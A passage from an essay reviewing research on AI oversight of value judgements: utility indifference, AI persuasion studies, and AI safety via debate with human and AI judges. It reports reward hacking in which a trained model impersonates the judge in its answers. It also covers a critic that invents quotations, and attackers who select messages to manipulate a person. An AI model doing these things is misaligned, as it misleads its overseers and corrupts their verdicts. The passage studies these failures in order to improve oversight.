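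One of Armstrong's remedies is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The AI may learn from an answer, but no action it takes may change its values in a direction it can predict. If it already expects to hear "cake", it must already value cakes accordingly. He shows that the rule has to hold given any fact the AI might learn. Otherwise, the AI might avoid being told that the right option is whichever one turns out to be harder. He doesn't know how to build an AI that follows this rule.

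His other remedy is to compensate the AI for changes in its values. If it switches from values *u* to values *v*, its score becomes:

*v* − E(*v* if it switches) + E(*u* if it doesn't)

E is how much the AI expects to achieve. The subtraction cancels what it expects to gain under its new values, and the addition replaces what it would have expected under the old ones. The AI therefore gains nothing by encouraging or blocking the switch.

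An Arthur built this way would have no reason either to skew Hugh's reading or to make it fair. Armstrong acknowledges that indifference alone doesn't give an AI any incentive to learn the right values. A designer would have to add that incentive separately, which would interfere with the indifference.

Under Christiano's approach, Hugh could rate the choice of arguments like any other action. He would presumably give a skewed selection a low rating if he understood what Arthur had done. But to judge the selection properly, he would have to reflect on it, and someone would have to choose which arguments he heard about the selection.

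### An AI that means well

Even if Arthur has no stake in the verdict and wants Hugh to get it right, Arthur still needs to know which arguments are good, and it may have learned this from people's ratings. Training on ratings rewards whatever raters like, which includes sound reasoning but also fluency, confidence and familiar conclusions. Raters can't check a moral argument the way they can check a calculation, so the training can't separate sound arguments from those that merely convince people. Arthur might then offer Hugh its most persuasive arguments, believing they are its best.

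Removing Arthur's stake in the verdict wouldn't solve this problem. Arthur's developer could penalise it for convincing raters of something provably false, but this works only for questions with provable answers. Arthur might learn to be careful about those questions and remain as persuasive and unreliable about everything else.

Wei Dai expects developers to optimise AIs for persuasion, and doubts that people will know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. A commenter asked him why this was more pressing than, say, an AI proposing bad economic policies that look good. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. A mistaken moral theory could be harder to reverse, because people who accept it may not think it needs correcting.

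In an exchange with Christiano, Dai described an attack that would look like an ordinary conversation about philosophy. The attacker's AI would choose what to say in order to lead Christiano to a particular conclusion. It might rely on a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his own AI could detect, unless someone had already worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning can be trusted.

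Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If the attacker's AI drafts many messages and sends the one it predicts will mislead him most, an equally capable AI on his side can make the same prediction and warn him. An AI that acts on his judgement can also correct for the attack. If Arthur knows a message will raise Hugh's rating of the dam by 0.2 for bad reasons, it can allow for that when estimating what Hugh would have concluded after better reflection. The attack might still make Hugh's rating less informative, but the attacker couldn't predictably move Arthur's estimate in a chosen direction.

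This defence becomes harder if every message is one that an honest person might have sent. Suppose ordinary messages about the dam are equally likely to favour it or oppose it, and each multiplies or divides Hugh's odds in favour of the dam by 1.1. The attacker's AI drafts five and sends the one that most favours the dam. All five drafts will oppose the dam only about 3 per cent of the time. After 24 such messages, Hugh's confidence in the dam would typically have risen from 50 per cent to about 90.

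Christiano expects a defender to notice when messages keep favouring the same conclusion. But he accepts that the defender may be unable to tell whether an attacker is selecting the messages or honest discussion leads to that conclusion, because it can't see the drafts an attacker rejected. If the dam is a good idea, most honest messages will favour it too. He compares the problem to computer security, and thinks society may fail to cope with it in practice, though he doesn't consider it especially hard in principle.

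Dai considered a filter that would flag anything an unmanipulated person would be unlikely to say. He worried that it would also flag statements from people who had honestly changed their minds, so moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted. Christiano would rather have the defender examine a message's likely effects than guess whether its sender is compromised.

If the designer publishes the pool, Hugh's defender can see which arguments the selector passed over, an advantage Christiano's defender lacks. It still needs some idea of what good reflection looks like, and Christiano concedes that nobody has defined the ideal process. For deliberate moral reflection, he suggests that people rely on carefully chosen data and tell their AIs not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. Someone trustworthy would again have to choose that data.

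### What AI persuaders can already do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.3 percentage points, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than those told to use storytelling, appeals to people's moral values or any other strategy the researchers tried. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

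Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Most claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies.

One part of the research resembles Arthur choosing arguments for Hugh. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though the models weren't asked to make false claims. Telling a model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but no significant gain in persuasion, so the false claims seem to be more a by-product of selecting for persuasion than the reason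 it worked.

Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The AIs moved opinion by about 14 points in the two main studies. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for cash prizes. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them raised this to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

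The advantage seems to come from volume. With no limits on its writing, an AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the coached debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Knowing more about an issue helped only a little. The AIs' advantage over humans was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

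Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports 2026 experiments on questions with correct answers. AI persuaders succeeded in 82 per cent of first trials when they argued for the truth and 60 per cent when they argued for a false answer. In final trials the figures were 81 and 78 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Misleading statements, including misleading omissions, appeared in about 37 per cent of conversations with AI persuaders and 25 per cent of conversations with human persuaders, though the reliability scores for this category were low.

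None of this evidence isolates the effect of choosing the arguments, because the AIs also controlled the wording and could answer objections. Participants in the political experiments heard one side for a few minutes, whereas Hugh would have hours and might hear the other side too. Some participants may also have changed their minds for good reasons, since most of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. But the results give a designer little reason to expect Hugh to notice if a capable AI chose his arguments badly.

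### Opponents

The remaining option is to let opponents each select arguments for one side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when such competition brings out the truth, assuming that informants can withhold information but not falsify it. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what information exists and what the informants want, because such a person can infer what a single informant's silence means. A less sophisticated decision maker can't generally rely on competition alone. But if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less knowledge and less skill at interpreting silence. This would suit Hugh, because an opponent would tell him what he might otherwise fail to infer.

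According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions for full disclosure is that at least one informant wants the truth known, whatever it is. Two opponents meet this condition if Hugh only has to decide for or against a dam. They might not meet it if one wants a large dam and the other a small one, because neither would want him to learn that the valley is better without a dam.

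Competition can also make informants reveal less. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two firms sell different drugs, and each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each firm can reveal whether its own drug works well for each patient, or reveal nothing.

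If both firms reveal this, each sells to 34 per cent of patients. If neither does, each sells to 25 per cent. If only one does, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival sells to 40, because patients who always buy something switch to the untested drug when they learn that the tested one won't work for them. Each firm therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If each firm could also test its rival's drug, it would gain by revealing the results, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

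The general condition is that each informant must be able to reveal alone as much as all of them could together. For Hugh, this means giving both opponents the whole pool, including the evidence about each other's proposals. If each saw only the evidence about their own proposal, the advocate for the large dam might keep quiet about the dam's faults, and nobody else could mention them.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the informants choose what to reveal at the same time. If they take turns, each may hold back something useful because revealing it would prompt a damaging reply. They further assume that nobody can drown out anyone else's information. This seems doubtful when an AI can make dozens of claims in a few minutes and gains influence by doing so. An opponent with a weak case could fill most of Hugh's four hours with minor points, leaving him little time for the one objection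 that matters. The designer would need to limit how much of Hugh's time each side can use.

A designer can also divide the work. A curator could maintain the pool, each opponent could choose from all of it, and Hugh could reserve some time for arguments that neither side picked. Arthur could suggest additions to the pool, where everyone could examine them, without deciding which ones Hugh hears. But if the opponents are copies of the same AI, trained on the same people's ratings, they may overlook the same arguments, including sound ones that those raters never found convincing.

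## Putting opposing sides before the overseer

An opponent who had read the whole pool could tell Hugh about the objections a selector left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through contests between such opponents.

### The 2018 proposal

In a debate, two AI agents see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. That agent wins and the other loses. Both can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself. After training, the AI can answer questions without holding a debate, because it should have learned to open with an answer it could defend. For Arthur, that would mean choosing actions that Hugh would still favour after hearing the best objections to them.

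Irving and colleagues imagine someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each gained by mentioning a fact that the other had no reason to bring up. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. The debate should therefore go on until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

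The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, agents do best by being honest, because their opponents will expose any dishonesty. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as empirical and say it has to be tested in each setting.

A debate can be short even if the pool is enormous, because the agents follow a single line of disagreement instead of listing every argument. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 arguments, and Alice says that 600 of them favour the dam when only 500 do. Bob can ask for her count in each half of the list. At least one of those counts must be too high, so he picks a half where it is and asks her to split that half and count again. After about ten rounds they have narrowed the dispute to one argument, which Hugh can read himself. Irving and colleagues use this method to check a count of prime numbers. They also prove that, if agents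 of unlimited ability play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

The method works for counting because the two halves add up to the whole. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it would work when considerations combine less simply. Hugh's view of the dam may depend on how the flooding, the electricity and the promises made to the valley's residents bear on one another, and he can't check that by looking at just one of them.

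"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the agents took turns revealing. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel, so the one arguing for the wrong digit could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly from six random pixels, but 88.9 per cent when an honest agent and a dishonest one chose the pixels.

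The dishonest agent here could steer the judge almost entirely by selecting what to show, and an opponent largely prevented this. However, the dishonest agent had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. When it could win by getting the judge to accept any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. A designer should therefore make both sides state their positions before they choose arguments for Hugh.

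### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Researchers usually test whether the opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles a reflection in which Arthur alone chooses what Hugh hears.

Some of the early research used people in place of AIs. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked in 2019 for ways to let non-experts get correct answers from experts. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that practice made debaters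 more useful to the judge. The benefits of debate were much less consistent when judges had the same information as the debaters. Hugh would be in between, since he could read any item in the pool but doesn't have time to read them all.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 human judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Before and after a debate or consultancy, judges chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. For example, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false alternative was that it funded exploratory research into them and then lost interest.

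Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements. Each made three contributions of up to 100 words, without seeing what the other was writing in the same round. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 judges in the debate experiment. Among the 80 judges in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Carro and colleagues' percentages imply the following counts.

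| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 | 41 |
| Right afterwards | 53 | 39 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

Debate misled a far smaller share of the judges who were already right than consultancy did (11 per cent against 44), but it did not correct a larger share of those who were wrong (35 per cent against 41). The consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and seems to have moved judges towards whichever it was defending. An opponent might therefore help Hugh mainly by stopping Arthur from talking him out of a correct view.

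The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the judges' final accuracy may have been no better than guessing. With 92 judges, 57.6 per cent is compatible with anything from about 47 to 68 per cent. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Accuracy among judges with a mistaken general belief rose from 20 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

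Consultancy raised judges' confidence more than debate did but didn't improve their overall accuracy. If Hugh heard only from Arthur, he might feel surer of his verdict than he would after a debate, with less reason to feel sure. Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. In a larger group of judges who had read a debate, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

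Another 89 judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 50.6 per cent on the question they had answered beforehand. It remains unclear whether a debate improves people's understanding of a subject or only their answer to the question debated.

### AI judges

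Hugh could never sit through a debate for every decision, so a designer might want a language model to judge in his place. For this reason, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. But Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges much less reliably than it helped people.

Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, which left less room for improvement. GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and three other commercial models showed no significant change.

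To make the models start from mistaken beliefs as often as the people did, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. But it moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief the researchers had given it, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some of the results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

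Three small open models were very sensitive to order. Without any assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B chose the true statement 83 per cent of the time when the argument for it came first and 42 per cent when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68 and 27 per cent. Even when models were told to hold the true belief, their accuracy fell after debates in which the true side came second. Gemma's fell from 77 to 29 per cent, Llama's from about 81 to 54, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from about 81 to 59. The arguments were the same in both orders, so choosing which side went first would largely have decided these models' verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

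In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when an opponent helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed solutions to programming or logic problems, and a critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tried, judges did better with a critic than when they heard only the proposer defending its solution. The other two pairs showed no benefit. Where critics helped, judges gained 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly because they spotted more of the wrong ones.

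In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model had verified the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of those from consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those from debate. In the rest of the debate verdicts, it tended to summarise what the two sides had claimed. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an opponent could make Hugh lazier. He might weigh the two sides' claims against each other and stop examining the dam.

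In the programming tests, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, which suggests that judges benefited from the disagreement, not just from hearing more arguments. Later rebuttals added almost nothing. On the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict after the critic's first statement as after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

### Debaters trained to win

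Elasky and colleagues' critic had not been trained to win, but the 2018 proposal depends on that training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how such training affects both sides. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task well. The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, using verdicts from a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

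When the judge saw an answer alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic, although there was no critic in this setup. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers less than a third of the way through training, and in nearly all of them later. Training Arthur on Hugh's ratings would run the same risk.

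Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which they rewarded for making the judge favour the answer less. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but the stability matters more for a designer who can't measure accuracy and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

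Letting the model reply to the critic did not help the normal judge any further. It did help once the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was more accurate with a critique than with the answer alone, and more accurate still when it also saw the model's rebuttal. With the rebuttal, it was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with a critique.

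The critic's behaviour helps explain why. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Against the weakened judge it invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem. The rebuttal let the other side answer these bluffs, though the other side also used capital letters and made accusations. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree and had no training that rewarded bluffing, which may be why rebuttals made no difference there. If Hugh's verdicts have shaped the debaters, he should allow time for replies.

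Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debater can also win with a case that nobody can check. Suppose Alice argues that the dam is safe by dividing her case into 20 technical claims, all of which must be true. Both debaters know that one claim is false, but neither can work out which. If Bob has to name the false claim, he will probably choose wrongly and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments as early as 2020.

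*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the error to giving each of Alice's claims a probability. Alice then has to choose a claim and argue that his probability is too high or too low, and they examine that claim further in the same way. Bob wins if she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong. If he gives each of the 20 claims a 95 per cent chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36 per cent, so he has cast serious doubt on her case without knowing where the error is.

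An honest Alice can lose for the same reason. Her 20 claims might all be true, but if she can't show that they deserve more than 95 per cent each, her case still fails. At 99 per cent each, it would have had an 82 per cent chance of being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on its conclusion, and this one clearly isn't. They prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument, if one exists. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, stable or not, without needing much more computing power than the prover has. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors found and corrected.)

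The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable when fuzzy human judgements are involved, because people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on many imprecise claims fitting together exactly. That seems right for most long moral arguments. But the designer has to decide which side must prove its case, and tangled arguments will then favour the other side. If the dam's supporters must prove theirs, for example, tangled arguments favour leaving the valley alone.

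### Judges who make the same mistake

Both kinds of debate rely on the judge to get the small questions right. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. If Hugh wrongly believed that dams never fail, Alice could build her case on that belief, and Bob might not be able to talk him out of it in a few short statements. Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones but was slow to learn to persuade the judge, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

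In 2026 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They suggested that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk. If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 65 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one judge. If their mistakes are independent but each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time.

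Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. They put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. These majorities were right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 63 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges' votes raised these figures to 46 and 65 per cent. When people discussed the debate with one another, their confidence rose by about five points but their accuracy did not improve.

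Results for AI juries were weaker. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help, and forcing copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58 to 64 per cent, but the judges differed in both underlying model and assigned personality, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

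A jury can also change whose verdict Arthur follows. If the jurors were copies of Hugh, the verdict would still be his, but they would share his mistakes. A jury of other people might have different values. One compromise is to let a varied jury settle factual disputes within the debate and let Hugh decide how much each fact matters.

### Unequal sides and missing points

A debate can make a weak case look stronger than it is, as can calling an equal number of witnesses for each side. A debate would create this false balance if its rules required someone to argue against a dam that is clearly worth building and gave them half the time.

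Carro and colleagues' experiment with human judges is somewhat reassuring. Every false statement had a capable advocate with the same word limit as the true one, yet only 4 of the 38 judges who started out right abandoned the correct answer. But the questions were factual, and an opponent can often show that a factual claim is wrong.

Irving and colleagues instead proposed letting the agents choose their sides. If the dam is clearly a good idea, both can argue for it and compete to explain why. An agent can also point out that most arguments favour the dam, and its opponent can dispute that. But Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding once it was rewarded for winning, which suggests that letting agents agree may not be enough.

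Letting agents choose their sides can also lead them to side with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, told models what kind of person would judge them before letting them pick a side. The models tended to pick the side that this person would presumably favour, even when they had taken the opposite view earlier. If both debaters did this with Hugh, they would both argue for his side, and he would never hear the other. A designer could hide Hugh's opinions from the agents, though an agent trained on his past verdicts might still guess them. Alternatively, the designer could assign the sides and give Hugh an honest summary of how the pool divides.

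Some considerations help neither side. As the economic models of rival informants showed, advocates of a large dam and a small one may both keep quiet about the case for no dam. The 2018 rules partly deal with this, because Bob can win by opening with "no dam" if that is the best answer, but he has to think of it at the start. In the holiday example, Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali was better than Alaska.

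Other points don't fit any answer, such as the objection that someone should ask the residents before anyone decides. Irving and colleagues considered using a new pair of agents at every step, each trying to make a more useful statement than its rival. A later pair would have no reason to defend what an earlier pair had said, so they would be freer to raise something new. But Hugh would have to judge each statement separately, which is harder than judging a whole debate. An amateur can usually tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, but not which moves were mistakes. A new pair also wouldn't raise a point that neither agent had thought of, or one that they expected Hugh to dismiss.

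### Questions without an answer key

All the measures of accuracy so far depend on knowing the right answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether truth would still have the advantage in debates about statements that are hard to check. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could easily believe debate would work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that, without an objective truth, judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk.

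In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues tested debate on such questions. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's views were consistent. The models then debated one another, or acted as lone consultants, in front of a weaker AI judge. The researchers instructed the judge to be objective, regardless of what the debaters had been told about its personality.

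There were no correct answers to count, so Carro and colleagues measured which side won. Models won more often when they defended their own earlier views, in both debate and consultancy. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing for something one doesn't believe.

The result is less comforting for Hugh, because a model's view of a moral dilemma comes from its training, and defending that view well doesn't make it right, or make it Hugh's. If both debaters favor duty over mercy, the one who argues for duty has an advantage, and Hugh's verdict may drift towards the models' values. The judge was also a language model, so it may have agreed with the debaters from the start rather than been persuaded by them. An experiment with human judges whose own views were known could help separate these explanations.

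The researchers also had another model compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against the debater's own view. It rated the arguments against that view as better, especially for clarity and relevance, even though they lost more debates. On a moral question, a designer has no third measure for deciding whether to trust the quality ratings or the debate results. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage. But the small open models in the later experiments favoured whichever argument came first, so a designer can't assume that the same place in the order helps with every judge and format.

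Debaters should also have an incentive to expose each other's omissions in the factual parts of a moral question. If Alice says the dam will displace 40 families and the true figure is 400, Bob has as much reason to correct her as in any other debate. He can also point out that she relies on a principle she rejected earlier, or that Hugh has judged a similar case differently.

Debate helps less once the agents agree about the facts. In the example of the three claims about the drowning child, the expensive suit and the difference between the two cases, Alice can defend buying the suit by denying that the cases are alike, and Bob can attack it by insisting that they are. Neither has to lie. If Hugh has no settled view about which claim to give up, the winner may be whoever frames the choice better. The theory of prover-estimator debate assumes that human judgement gives a definite answer to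 each small question at the end of the chain. That assumption fails if Hugh's answer depends on how the agents arrived at the question.

Two of the safeguards in the 2018 proposal don't need an answer key. One is to reward an agent for successfully arguing that a question can't be settled. In the suit example, Alice could show that Hugh's own views support more than one consistent answer, and Bob would have to find a reason that decides between them. The judge has to be strict, because agents could otherwise win by claiming that nothing can ever be known.

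The other safeguard is to ask for Hugh's opinion at several points in the debate. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't working if each new statement is still swinging the judge to the other side at the end. A designer could run this test on copies of Hugh and take the real verdict from another copy who gives no interim ratings, because giving them can make a judge put more weight on the latest item. A settled opinion wouldn't prove that the verdict was right, since there may have been no opponent left who could see what was wrong with Alice's case. But if Hugh is still changing his mind when the debate ends, Arthur would be acting on a verdict that depended on who happened to speak last.

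## Setting the order, length and wording

Speaking last isn't always an advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. The side that spoke first won 61 per cent of the verdicts, even though its opponent always spoke last.

### Detective stories with known culprits

In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent rival. Each AI made three speeches, in which it retold the facts, argued for its accusation and rebutted the other side. The judges saw only the debate, not the story. They read the speeches in order, could go back to earlier ones, and earned a small bonus for picking the culprit.

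Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. In the debates without special rhetoric, which 72 people judged, they were right 75 per cent of the time when that debater spoke first and 32 per cent when that debater spoke second.

However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so these figures compare different stories as well as different orders. Readers' votes on the website that published the stories roughly show how hard each one was. The table counts only guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate, and its last column covers the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

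| Story | Who spoke first | Readers' guilty votes that went to the culprit | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Culprit's accuser | 84% | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | Culprit's accuser | 53% | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Rival's accuser | 86% | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Rival's accuser | 58% | 29% |

Each order was used for one story that readers found easy and one they found hard, so the difficulty of the mysteries probably doesn't explain the gap. But a debate can obscure the clue that readers of the full story relied on, and this may have happened more in some stories than in others. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two stories with the best results were both ones where the culprit's accuser spoke first. Liu and colleagues' significance test doesn't account for this, because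 it treats the 369 judges as independent and ignores which story each one read.

They also tested wording and length by rewriting one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four devices:

- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to a fact from the opening speech.
- Jargon: the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or technical terms.
- Fallacies: the speaker relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
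- Length: the speaker adds a second reason, with its own supporting facts.

Together, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on order, because each story appeared with the devices on either side.

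The 8.6 points are half the gap between the first speaker's share of verdicts when using a device (67 per cent) and when the opponent used one (50 per cent). The first speaker won 71 per cent in the plain debates, so the devices may have helped the second speaker catch up without helping the first. This is uncertain because only 72 people judged plain debates.

Two features of the experiment probably made the devices look stronger than they would be in practice. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody could object to the jargon or point out the fallacy, whereas Hugh's debaters should be able to do both.

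### Why the advantage changes sides

In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates on subjective questions, the second speaker had the advantage, with an extra chance to attack and a closing statement that the opponent had no turn to answer. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) likewise reports that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last.

In the detective debates, the second speaker had the last word but little other advantage, because the AIs wrote their main arguments independently and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's argument rather than its actual words. The first speaker introduced the case to judges who knew nothing about it, and the judges may have fitted everything they read afterwards into that account.

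Speaking order may also affect AI judges differently from people. When six language models judged the four plain debates, they chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. That majority is too small to show a preference for the second speaker, but the models showed no sign of the human preference for the first.

Going first can also change what everyone else says. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker AI model and one stronger model debate 798 multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer, with no outside judge. When the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one of their answers, it adopted the strong model's answer 80 per cent of the time if that model spoke first and 59 per cent if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8 per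 cent when the strong model spoke first and 66.4 per cent when it spoke last.

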